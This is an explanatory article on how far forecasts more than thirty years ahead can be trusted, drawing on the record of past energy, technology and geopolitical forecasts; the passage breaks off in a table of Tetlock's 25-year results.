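# Limits of Forecasts More Than Thirty Years Ahead, and How to State Their Uncertainty

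## What is a forecast of more than thirty years, and why does anyone make one?

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to describe conditions decades ahead, such as how much electricity a country will use or what a technology will cost. Forecasters have no agreed definition of where the long range begins. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of American energy forecasts, sets the threshold at two decades. A forecast of more than thirty years made in 2026 describes conditions in 2057 or later. Governments and companies ask for such forecasts because the things they build last that long. A power station that a utility orders in 2026 may open in the mid-2030s and run for forty years, so whoever signs the contract is making an assumption about demand in the 2070s, even if no one writes it down.

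### The basic terms

An invented country uses 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 (one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Its energy ministry asks an analyst to forecast demand in 2060. The forecast's *horizon*, the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is about, is 34 years.

Over that stretch small differences in growth matter a great deal. The American Public Power Association, summarising the US government's 2026 outlook, reports growth in electricity use of 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050. If the analyst borrows those two rates and runs them on to 2060, the results are:

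- at 0.9% a year, 100 × 1.009³⁴ ≈ 136 terawatt-hours
- at 1.6% a year, 100 × 1.016³⁴ ≈ 172 terawatt-hours

A difference of 0.7 percentage points has become a difference of 36 terawatt-hours, more than a third of what the country uses today.

Suppose the analyst now works out what happens if every present law stays in force, and gets 140 terawatt-hours. This is a *projection*, a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. But the analyst doesn't expect the laws to stay the same for 34 years, and thinks a later parliament will probably phase out gas heating, which would raise demand to about 150. That second figure is a *forecast*, which is what the analyst expects to happen, allowing for all changes, including changes in policy. If parliament does act in 2031, the projection of 140 is not wrong, because it applies only if present laws stay in force, but the forecast is wrong if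 demand turns out to be far from 150, whatever laws are passed.

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) drew the same distinction between projections and forecasts, but observed that policy analysts and decision makers often use projections as forecasts. They did the same in their own tests.

A *scenario* is an internally consistent set of assumptions about the future and the results that follow from them, usually without a probability. In one scenario for the invented country, drivers and householders switch to electricity quickly, the grid companies build the lines to carry the load, and demand reaches 172 terawatt-hours. The need for consistency rules out, for example, a heat pump in every house with no new power lines, because the grid could not supply them all. Craig and colleagues separate methods for estimating what is likely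 from methods for exploring what is possible, given choices a society might make. They put scenarios in the second group.

Publishers of scenarios usually pick one as a baseline for comparing the rest. Readers often take this baseline, called the *reference case*, for a forecast. For that reason, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The agency explained in a footnote that people had frequently mistaken the case for its preferred, safest or most likely one. The EIA builds the case exactly as before, in this edition from laws and regulations in force in December 2025. On the web page where the EIA describes the 2026 cases, the introduction still compares them with "the Reference case".

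Other bodies issue the same warning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, described baseline scenarios as counterfactual constructions, not predictions (IPCC, 2014). The International Energy Agency's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast. By the definition in the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". EIA does publish forecasts in the strict sense, in a separate monthly report, and those look two years ahead.

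Suppose the analyst adds a range of 90 to 240 terawatt-hours to the forecast of 150 and gives a 95% probability that demand will fall within it. This range is a *prediction interval*. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If 95% intervals are well calibrated, about ninety-five out of a hundred contain the outcome.

A single forecast cannot show whether its author is well calibrated. If demand in 2060 comes to 260 terawatt-hours, the analyst may have been overconfident or may have met the one case in twenty. Calibration alone is not enough, since a range of 10 to 2,000 terawatt-hours would almost never miss but would be useless to the ministry. Kaack and colleagues therefore also judge ranges by their sharpness, preferring the narrower of two well-calibrated ranges. Such scoring needs a long record of old forecasts and outcomes. Kaack and colleagues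 had more than thirty years of EIA outlooks and still considered their sample very small. An analyst forecasting 34 years ahead will probably have retired before the first result comes in.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The range of 90 to 240 lumps together several sorts of doubt, and they call for different treatment.

*Uncertainty about inputs* is doubt about the numbers that go into a model whose form the analyst trusts. The analyst may know how population affects electricity use but not whether the country will have 20 or 24 million people in 2060. This kind of uncertainty is the easiest to show, because the analyst can run the model again with other numbers. EIA does this in its side cases, where it varies economic growth, oil and gas resources or the cost of technologies.

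*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which relationships a model should contain. A model may assume that electricity demand rises with national income, but that relationship may no longer hold by 2060. Total energy use in the United States rose with the economy for decades before the 1973 oil embargo, but between 2000 and 2025, according to EIA figures, the economy grew by 2.2% a year while energy use fell by 0.1% a year. Most forecasts that Americans made in the 1970s of energy use in 2000 were too high. Rerunning a model with new inputs does not reveal this kind of uncertainty. Craig and colleagues add that experts usually cannot estimate the probability that their model has missed a crucial factor.

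*Deep uncertainty* exists where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For example, two competent teams might give the ministry incompatible accounts of how computing will affect demand by 2060, with no shared method for deciding between them, and a third party might dispute whether high demand would be a sign of prosperity or of waste. In climate research, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios that modelling groups around the world are to run next. It attaches no probabilities to them because researchers do not widely share the judgements needed to do so.

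*Irreducible uncertainty* is uncertainty that no data or modelling available at the time of the forecast could remove. For example, demand in 2060 may depend on a law passed in 2052.

These categories overlap, and people often confuse deep uncertainty with irreducible uncertainty. Deep uncertainty depends on how much experts agree, and it can shrink. For example, ten years of experience with a new kind of battery may settle a dispute about its cost. Irreducible uncertainty can exist even where experts agree completely. Nobody in 2026 can know how cold the second week of January 2060 will be, but meteorologists could agree fairly well on the odds. The hard cases for a forecast of the 2060s are those where nobody can know the outcome and experts disagree about the odds.

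### The year 2050 is too close

Most energy outlooks stop at 2050. The International Energy Forum's comparison of the leading ones, IEF (2026), groups its long-term material under 2035, 2040 and 2050, and EIA's cases also end in 2050. An outlook to 2050 published in 2020 had a thirty-year horizon, but one published in 2026 looks only 24 years ahead, too short to count as a forecast of more than thirty years. Forecasters tend to choose round-numbered years. Craig and colleagues noted that analysts in the 1970s routinely ended their forecasts at 2000 simply because it was a round number.

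An analyst with a question about the 2060s may therefore extend the trend from a published figure for 2050, but this widens the range of possible answers. In the invented country, demand in 2050 would be 124 terawatt-hours at growth of 0.9% a year and 146 at 1.6%, a gap of 22. By 2060 the gap would be 36, only because the same two growth rates have run for ten more years. In reality, each extra decade also leaves more time for the relationships in the model to break down.

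People in some fields routinely look beyond 2056. Van Vuuren and colleagues' scenarios run to 2100, with extensions as far as 2500. The extensions are deliberately stylised. They are meant for studying slow climate processes and whether those processes can reverse, which does not require knowing the economy of the 2400s. Demographers project populations many decades ahead and have an advantage over energy analysts, since everyone who will be over forty in 2067 is already alive. Pension accounts must cover similarly long periods, because a worker who joins a scheme at 22 this year may still be drawing from it in the 2090s. Planners of nuclear waste stores face the longest horizons of all. They can calculate with great confidence how the waste will decay, but not whether somebody will dig into it.

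### Why people make them anyway

Craig and colleagues argue that no method can consistently give accurate long-term forecasts of energy demand, because people keep inventing technologies and rearranging their societies. They still regard long-range forecasts as useful and list seven uses, which, they note, do not include accurate prediction. The list draws partly on earlier work by Hodges and Dewar at the research institute RAND.

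The most modest use of such a forecast is to find gaps and mistakes in current data. To project demand by sector, the ministry's analyst has to fill in a table of who uses electricity for what, and may discover that nobody has measured how much goes into pumping water on farms. If total supply and total use do not match, there is a mistake somewhere in the data. These findings are useful even if the figure for 2060 turns out to be badly wrong.

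People also make forecasts, less innocently, to persuade. In 1973, within a month of the first oil embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to end US oil imports by 1980. The accompanying graph had little or no analytical basis, according to Craig and colleagues, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. A 1962 forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission was subtler. To show a need for nuclear plants, the commission extended the historical growth of electricity demand and used optimistic cost estimates for nuclear power. Utilities then subsidised early orders. But demand grew more slowly after the oil shocks, the plants did not become cheaper as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped. Officials also commission forecasts to buy time, or to provide a technical justification for a decision they have already made on other grounds.

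Forecasting models are also used for training. Teachers have used them to show students how counterintuitive a complex system can be, and utility executives have practised on simulated markets before real ones opened. The models also help communication between specialists who would otherwise not talk, for instance when doctors, economists and educators have to agree on what drives a country's population. EIA's annual outlook does this on a larger scale by giving everybody a common baseline to argue with. Craig and colleagues also list the control of automatic systems, such as the traffic signals on motorway slip roads, although this has little to do with forecasting decades ahead. They include it because such a model only has to work and need not describe reality accurately.

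The remaining two uses come closest to what the ministry probably wants. One is to set limits on what is possible. In the 1970s, physicists meeting at Princeton used the laws of thermodynamics to calculate the minimum energy that various tasks require, and found great scope for efficiency. The analyst could set an upper limit in a similar way. Once every house has a heat pump, heating can add little more to demand unless houses become more numerous or larger. The other use is to help people think. At Royal Dutch Shell in the 1960s, Pierre Wack's group took managers through scenarios, including some in which oil-producing countries restricted supply. Nobody at Shell knew that an embargo would come in 1973, but Craig and colleagues credit the exercise with helping the company respond more readily when it did.

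The list gives good reason to think that an inaccurate forecast can be useful, but accuracy still matters. A bound is wrong if the outcome falls outside it. Craig and colleagues observe that investors routinely assess power plants using assumptions about future energy prices, and an investor who assumes the wrong price can lose money. They also argue that a forecast may turn out wrong because its warning led people to avoid the problem. This is a fair point, and much climate modelling aims to prompt that kind of response. But any forecaster whose number was wrong could make the same defence, so it needs evidence that people changed course because of the forecast. Such evidence exists for some energy studies of the 1970s, from interviews that researchers later held with the people involved.

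The ministry's analyst should therefore start by asking what the figure for 2060 is for. It needs an error range if it will inform a decision to build a dam, but not if it will go in a table that checks the national energy statistics. Craig and colleagues reckon that thousands of working hours go to waste every year because the people who order forecasts have no clear idea which decision they want to influence, or who will make it.

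## How accurate have long-range energy forecasts been?

Researchers have checked American forecasts from the 1970s more closely than any other long-range energy forecasts. Dozens of teams estimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000, and the Department of Energy charted their results in 1979. Craig and colleagues later added the actual figure, about 105 exajoules (an exajoule is 278 terawatt-hours). It was at the very bottom of the chart, lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible.

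Craig and colleagues give figures for four forecasts, one of them from the decade before:

| Forecast | Year of publication | Expected US energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Multiple of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 1.3 |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 1.9 |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | 1.6 |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 1.6 |

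Dupree and West made the last official forecast before the oil embargo of 1973. They expected energy use to grow by 3.6% a year, roughly the rate of the previous two decades, which would multiply it by 2.7 in 28 years. Growth of about 1.2% a year would have been enough to reach 105 exajoules in that time.

Energy use grew more slowly partly because the economy did, and partly because the two no longer rose in step. When energy prices jumped, heavy industry, small businesses and householders turned to more efficient equipment. Even forecasters writing after 1973, who knew about the higher prices, did not predict this response, according to Berkeley Lab, where two of the three reviewers worked.

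The 1979 forecast is the most instructive of the four because Hudson and Jorgenson overestimated consumption by 60% even though their price assumptions were accurate. They assumed oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2000, close to what Americans paid on average that year. Craig and colleagues cite later work by Sanstad and others, who found that forecasts of this type from 1980 give the correct consumption for 2000 only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's group attributed this to the way the models handled technology, which could not improve in response to events inside the model. Better price data would therefore not have corrected the forecast, because the uncertainty lay in the model's structure.

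One well-known scenario did get the total right. Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency and renewable power, set out a "soft path" for the United States to show that a low-energy future was feasible. His figure for 2000 was almost exactly right, but he had energy use falling by then, when in fact it grew by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. He was also badly wrong about the fuels. He expected no nuclear power in 2000 and gave renewables about a quarter of supply, whereas their actual share was 7%. (The shares that Craig and colleagues print do not add up to 100%, so they are safer as a rough guide than as exact figures.)

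Few people could have known at the time that Lovins was the one to believe. When researchers asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the major studies of the period, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the analytical quality of his work an E, the lowest mark, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus. Both groups seem to have graded largely according to their own opinions. His correct total doesn't prove the second group right, because his forecast of the fuel mix was far off.

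### Forecasts from the 1960s

A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, projected steady growth in energy use from 1960 to 2000. Energy use grew faster than projected in the 1960s and much more slowly after the 1973 oil embargo. By 1980 the two errors had cancelled out, and the forecast was almost exactly right. Anyone who checked it that year would have concluded that the method worked, but the forecast for 2000 was about a third too high. Hans Landsberg, the lead author, wrote in a retrospective that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing", usually without knowing it.

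Errors can also multiply. In its 1962 forecast, the Atomic Energy Commission extended the trend in electricity demand and assumed that nuclear plants would supply a rising share of it, which its staff chose by judgement. Both assumptions proved wrong, as growth in demand fell to a few percent a year and orders for nuclear plants largely stopped. If demand reaches half the expected level and nuclear plants supply half the expected share, they produce a quarter of the forecast output.

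Later official forecasts of nuclear power were also far too high. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, EIA expected the United States to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had 98. EIA expected nearly 700 of those gigawatts to be added in the 1990s, but capacity fell slightly that decade as old reactors closed.

Chauncey Starr, also writing in the 1960s, noticed that the share of American energy going into power stations had grown by 2.6% a year for decades. He extended this trend to 2000 and got a share of 50%, but the actual share was 33%. A share cannot grow exponentially forever, and Starr did not discuss at what level it would stop growing.

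By the late 1970s, nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning. Analysts at the California Energy Commission reasoned that demand from air conditioning could not grow much more, and that growth in electricity use would therefore slow. Their reasoning held up, as household electricity use for air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. Craig and colleagues point out that larger houses or cooler rooms could still have raised demand. Even so, the analysts had identified a reason for the trend to end, which they could not have done by extrapolating past growth.

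### The world in 2020 and 2030

In 1981, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published scenarios of world energy use up to 2030. Its team had settled most of the assumptions between 1976 and 1979, so the scenarios can now be checked against more than forty years of actual energy use.

*The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (Schrattenholzer, 1993) gives regional figures for energy use in 2020 that add up to 19.9 billion tonnes of oil equivalent in the high scenario and 13.4 billion in the low one. A third scenario, treated only as a sensitivity test, comes to 9.5 billion. The world used about 13 to 14 billion tonnes in 2020, depending on the method used to convert nuclear, wind and solar electricity into oil equivalent. The low scenario was therefore very close after four decades.

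The comparison for 2030 is nearly settled too. World use is now around 14 or 15 billion tonnes a year. It would have to grow by about a third in the four years to 2030 to reach even the high scenario's level for 2020. World use has already passed the 2030 demand in the third scenario, "16 Terawatt", which is named for that demand and equals about 12 billion tonnes a year.

This is probably the best result in the whole record, but it should be discounted somewhat because the team published a wide range of scenarios and nobody in 1981 could know which one to plan on. The team did give a rough probability of 50% that demand would end up between the low and high scenarios. Demand in 2020 was so close to the low scenario that whether it counts as inside the range depends on the accounting method. Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, conceded that the 16-terawatt scenario had deserved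 as much attention as the high one.

The forecasts for individual energy sources were also much less accurate than those for the total. IIASA's low scenario for nuclear power in 2020 was at least three times the median in Schrattenholzer's 1992 poll of energy analysts. IIASA's team had extended the rapid growth of the 1970s. They also forecast less natural gas than most of the analysts polled in 1992. The poll's forecast of the total was accurate, and its regional medians for 2020 sum to 12.7 billion tonnes, a little below the actual figure.

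Critics also objected to how the IIASA study produced its numbers. Craig and colleagues recount that Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at the institute, reproduced the multimillion-dollar project's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main input assumptions. He concluded that the figures for energy supply were opinion. The good match in 2020 doesn't answer that objection. The team judged total demand well but not reactors, and the computer model had little influence on either judgement.

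Few of the critics offered numbers of their own. Goldemberg and colleagues did in 1988, with a base case of 7.9 billion tonnes for 2020, a figure the world had passed by 1990. Schrattenholzer fairly declines to count this as a failed forecast, because the group was describing an energy system it thought desirable.

### Thirty-year views of the fuel mix

Changes in forecasters' expectations are also informative, even where nobody has scored them against outcomes. *Thirty-five years of long-run energy forecasting* (Hourcade and Nadaud, 2010) reviewed 116 scenarios from a 36-year period beginning at the end of the 1960s. It tracked the shares that forecasters expected fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables to have in 2010 and thirty years after each forecast. From 1970 onwards, forecasters became less confident in nuclear power and in a move away from fossil fuels. Their hopes for renewables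 rose at first, declined in the 1980s and 1990s, and recovered slightly after the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997.

Nadaud and two other colleagues later enlarged the collection to 417 scenarios from 122 studies. *Two historical changes in the narrative of energy forecasts* (Ha-Duong, Nadaud and Jegard, 2016) converted the scenarios to a thirty-year horizon and took the median of each study. In the late 1970s, forecasters expected nuclear power to supply more than 25% of primary energy thirty years later. By the mid-1980s they expected about 5%, and most of the fall came before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Three older studies, excluded from the analysis, had put nuclear power's share at 50%, 50% and 25%.

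The expected share of fossil fuels rose from about 70% in 1977 to about 90% around 2000, then fell back to 70% by 2014. Most of that fall was offset by renewables, whose expected share rose from about 7% to more than 20%.

The energy system changes too slowly to have caused these reversals. A thirty-year forecast made in 1978 is for 2008, and one made in 1986 is for 2016. For both to be right, nuclear power's share would have had to fall by four-fifths between 2008 and 2016. At least one generation of forecasters was therefore badly wrong, whatever the actual outcome.

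Ha-Duong and colleagues also found that studies from the same five-year period differed little compared with the changes from one period to the next. An analyst in 1980 who used the spread of current forecasts to measure uncertainty would therefore have been far too confident. Ha-Duong and colleagues attribute the shifts mostly to real changes in society. They may be right, but earlier forecasters needed to foresee those changes.

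### Shorter horizons, and errors that cancel

Forecasts of total energy use about ten years ahead have been much more accurate. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) compared EIA's reference projections since 1982 with actual consumption. The average error was about 2% for horizons under ten years and about 4% at 10 to 13 years. At 14 and 15 years it was 8% to 10%, but only one projection reached that far. About one percentage point of the error came from year-to-year fluctuations, such as those due to weather, which the models are not designed to predict.

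A 4% error sounds like a success, until one looks underneath. Energy use is the product of two things, the size of the economy and the energy it uses per dollar of output, which economists call energy intensity. At horizons of ten years or more EIA's projections were over 15% too high for the economy and over 15% too low for intensity. With an error of exactly 15% in each, the total comes to

1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98

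or 2% below the truth. O'Neill and Desai draw an awkward conclusion from this: if EIA had corrected only one of the two, its consumption figures would have got worse. They also found no evidence that the projections had improved since 1982, although the agency replaced its model with a more detailed one in 1994.

Price forecasts have been the least accurate. O'Neill and Desai cite a study by Huntington of several models' 1980 projections for 1990. The projected oil price was wrong by a factor of two to three, but projected oil consumption was off by only about 2%, because demand responded so little to price over the decade. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* shows the same contrast, with average errors of 2% to 3% for petroleum consumption and 21% to 64% for oil and gas prices, depending on which editions are averaged.

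Percentage errors can mislead when the actual value is close to zero, because dividing by it makes even a small error look large. EIA explains in a note to its 2022 review that the average percentage error for US net imports of natural gas rose sharply as those imports approached zero, before the country became a net exporter.

### Coal and gas since 2008

The recent record is worse for individual fuels. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares editions since 2005 with what happened. Total energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s while edition after edition projected growth, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

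Gas production grew faster than in nearly all of EIA's cases because longer horizontal wells and better fracturing let drillers extract gas cheaply from shale. In some years, production exceeded even the case EIA designed to represent abundant supply. Cheap gas then displaced coal in power stations, and coal use fell faster than in the reference case and most of the alternatives. EIA's high-growth cases often overestimated coal use even more, because they assumed a larger economy that would burn more coal.

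In *Nobody knows the future of energy*, Dessler (2026) plotted EIA's annual electricity projections against the outcomes. In 2008, EIA projected that coal-fired generation would rise. It began to fall immediately, but EIA did not project a long-term decline until 2023. The projections looked better when Dessler added coal and gas together, because gas was replacing coal and the overestimate for coal partly offset the underestimate for gas. The combined projection is useful for estimating roughly how much electricity fossil fuels will generate, but useless to the owner of a coal plant.

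Some of this is not forecasting error, because the reference cases leave out future laws. EIA points out that new laws have usually reduced energy intensity, so the cases tend to overstate it. They understated wind and solar power partly because Congress kept extending tax credits that were due to expire. Dessler finds that the 2026 projections, which follow the reversal of the Biden administration's climate law, differ sharply from those of 2023 and 2025, which include it. But no law produced the shale boom, which was one of the largest misses.

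Utilities' forecasts have had the same problem as EIA's. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) examined forecasts that twelve western US utilities made in the mid-2000s. Most overestimated growth in both consumption and peak demand, and a main reason was that they expected too much economic growth.

The International Energy Agency has a similar record worldwide. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* discusses a 2025 study in which Lopez and colleagues compared the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. The scenarios based on existing policy tracked total demand well. The 2006 to 2008 editions projected a huge increase in coal-fired electricity, but the agency had cut that projection substantially by 2010.

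In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) cite several such comparisons to argue that decision makers give energy models more authority than the record supports. They object to people using the results as if someone had foreseen unforeseeable events, but they don't blame modellers for missing those events.

### How few forecasts can be checked

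Very little of this evidence concerns horizons of more than thirty years. Dupree and West forecast 28 years ahead, Hudson and Jorgenson only 21, and EIA's 2005 outlook is now 21 years old. Four of the forecasts with published comparisons here extend beyond thirty years: the Atomic Energy Commission's, the study by Resources for the Future, Starr's extrapolations (if they date from before 1970), and the IIASA scenarios. Three of these four concern the same country in the same year.

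The dozens of forecasts from the 1970s are statistically closer to one test than to fifty, because the forecasters were all trying to predict the same quantity and nearly all failed to anticipate the same response to the oil shocks. Researchers also can't easily find out why an old forecast failed. Lady (2010), in *Evaluating long term forecasts*, notes that the obvious method is to rerun the original model with the true inputs, but forecasters generally do not keep the old software and hardware working for decades.

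Four cases show that large errors happen. A competent official forecast of a national total can be nearly twice the outcome after 28 years, and a forecast for a single technology can be wrong by a factor of ten. But four cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and an average error calculated from them for a 34-year horizon would be almost meaningless.

The shorter record, in which errors grew from about 2% to about 4% over 13 years, is a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast for the 2060s. O'Neill and Desai chose a period with no major energy crisis, while the period covered by the 1970s forecasts included the oil shocks. That difference probably explains at least as much of the contrast between errors of 4% and errors of 60% or more as the extra years do. A longer horizon also gives more time for a disruption of this kind to occur.

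Analysts also cannot correct for a known bias, because its direction changes. American projections of total energy use were too high in the 1970s, too low on average between 1982 and 2000, and too high again after 2005. An analyst who lowered every projection to correct for the errors of the 1970s would have made the next two decades of projections less accurate.

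## How well have experts foreseen technology and world events decades ahead?

Energy forecasters predict quantities that statisticians have measured for decades. People who forecast inventions or wars usually have to judge whether something will happen at all, and by when. Their record is easier to check in one respect, because futurists often publish long lists of predictions that can each be scored separately.

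The most famous list appeared in 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, named a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities to rate them. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the five grades ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, down to "What?", for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average grade was at least "Okay", the second best.

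Accuracy differed greatly by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or less in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence.

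Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967, when computers had long been getting cheaper and more capable. His explanation is plausible, but he found it after he knew which field had done best. Electricity demand had also grown steadily for decades by the 1960s, and forecasters who extended that trend to 2000 were badly wrong.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the hundred estimates, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser resolves the ambiguity using their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have considered the innovations on the main list more likely than that. Only about half that proportion of the main list came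 true.

### Why success rates range from 14% to 76%

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) collected forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The predicted dates were too early about as often as too late, so shifting them all in one direction wouldn't make them more accurate.

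Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. If the forecast was for 2020, the window was 2014 to 2026. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38% to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did, even though their windows were wider. But Fye and colleagues had removed horizons above twenty years as outliers, so the 14% does not directly measure the accuracy of forecasts for thirty years or more.

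Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favorable result. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with at least four scientists assessing each statement. The average score was 0.76.

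The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap between 76% and 14%. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if, by 2020, the technology had passed its final tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use anywhere in the developed world. A weapon that appeared in 2003 counted the same as one that appeared in 2019. They also left out statements too vague to assess. But they were strict about caveats, and scored a statement that a technology was possible if research went well as a flat prediction.

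As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Forecasts about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since 36 of the 38 forecasts in the first group were at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 in the second.

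Kott and Perconti admit that they did not count the technologies forecasters missed, which is a serious omission. A forecaster who predicted ten minor developments but missed the one that changed warfare would get a perfect score. The same problem matters for energy analysts, because a forecaster in 2000 could have been right about every type of power station and still have missed the shale boom.

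Studies at horizons of thirty years are very rare. Besides Albright's, Kott and Perconti cite one by Parente and Anderson-Parente, who in 2011 checked 18 predictions made in 1981 about mental health care. The forecasters had predicted that nine developments would occur and nine would not, and they were right about thirteen. Flipping a coin for each development would give about nine right answers on average, and thirteen or more about one time in twenty.

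### Why the record is hard to read

Most old forecasts have no baseline, such as a coin flip, to compare them with. This is one of several reasons why Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn very little from the historical record. Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He commissioned Fye's team to do another study, on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too.

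The first difficulty in checking old forecasts is vague wording. A forecaster in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how reliable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check. Some precise forecasts are also hard to check, such as one from 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. The researchers found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000.

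Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Without a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the trend, nobody can tell whether a futurist got a high score through skill or by predicting the obvious.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies later checked how the forecasts had turned out. Official energy forecasts are better in some of these respects, because they give numbers in standard units and agencies such as EIA review their own past forecasts. But they seldom include probabilities either.

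In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) read the evidence more favourably. Then co-head of Open Philanthropy, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions, and Arb used only their non-fiction. Nearly all the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky called the three "mediocre" as a group but not hopeless, and thought Asimov's record impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious.

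Karnofsky acknowledges that he had no benchmark and that others might judge the same predictions differently. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, did come to a much harsher view, though mostly of other people. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Those who did better, in his assessment, knew one subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. (He picked several of them from memory, which he admits may have biased the comparison.)

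The scores are unreliable because scorers disagree. Kurzweil claimed 86% accuracy, but Luu got 7% from a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of that figure. Scores can differ even under the same rules. When Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model re-score some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's three-point scale, seven of the ten it could match received the same score as before. A reader therefore learns little from an essayist's 50% hit rate without also looking at the predictions.

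Karnofsky asked this question to respond to critics who dismissed his AI forecasts by saying that futurists are always wrong. His evidence is good enough for that, but it is much less useful to an analyst who needs to know how far to trust a particular forecast for 2060.

### The 25-year test

In March 2023 Muehlhauser updated his article with a note about new evidence from a study that avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated people for the probabilities of events up to 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts. Open Philanthropy was among the study's funders.

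Tetlock avoided hopeless questions, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, and very easy ones, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb. In each round, the forecasters judged how likely each of about twenty candidate countries was to conduct at least one verifiable test explosion and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular countries' borders.

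Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, of whom eleven counted as nuclear specialists and nine as specialists in borders and secession. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A person who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

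The results for the 25-year forecasts were:

| | Nuclear specialists | Others, on nuclear questions | Border specialists | Others, on border questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to changes that happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| Average probability given to changes that did not happen | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
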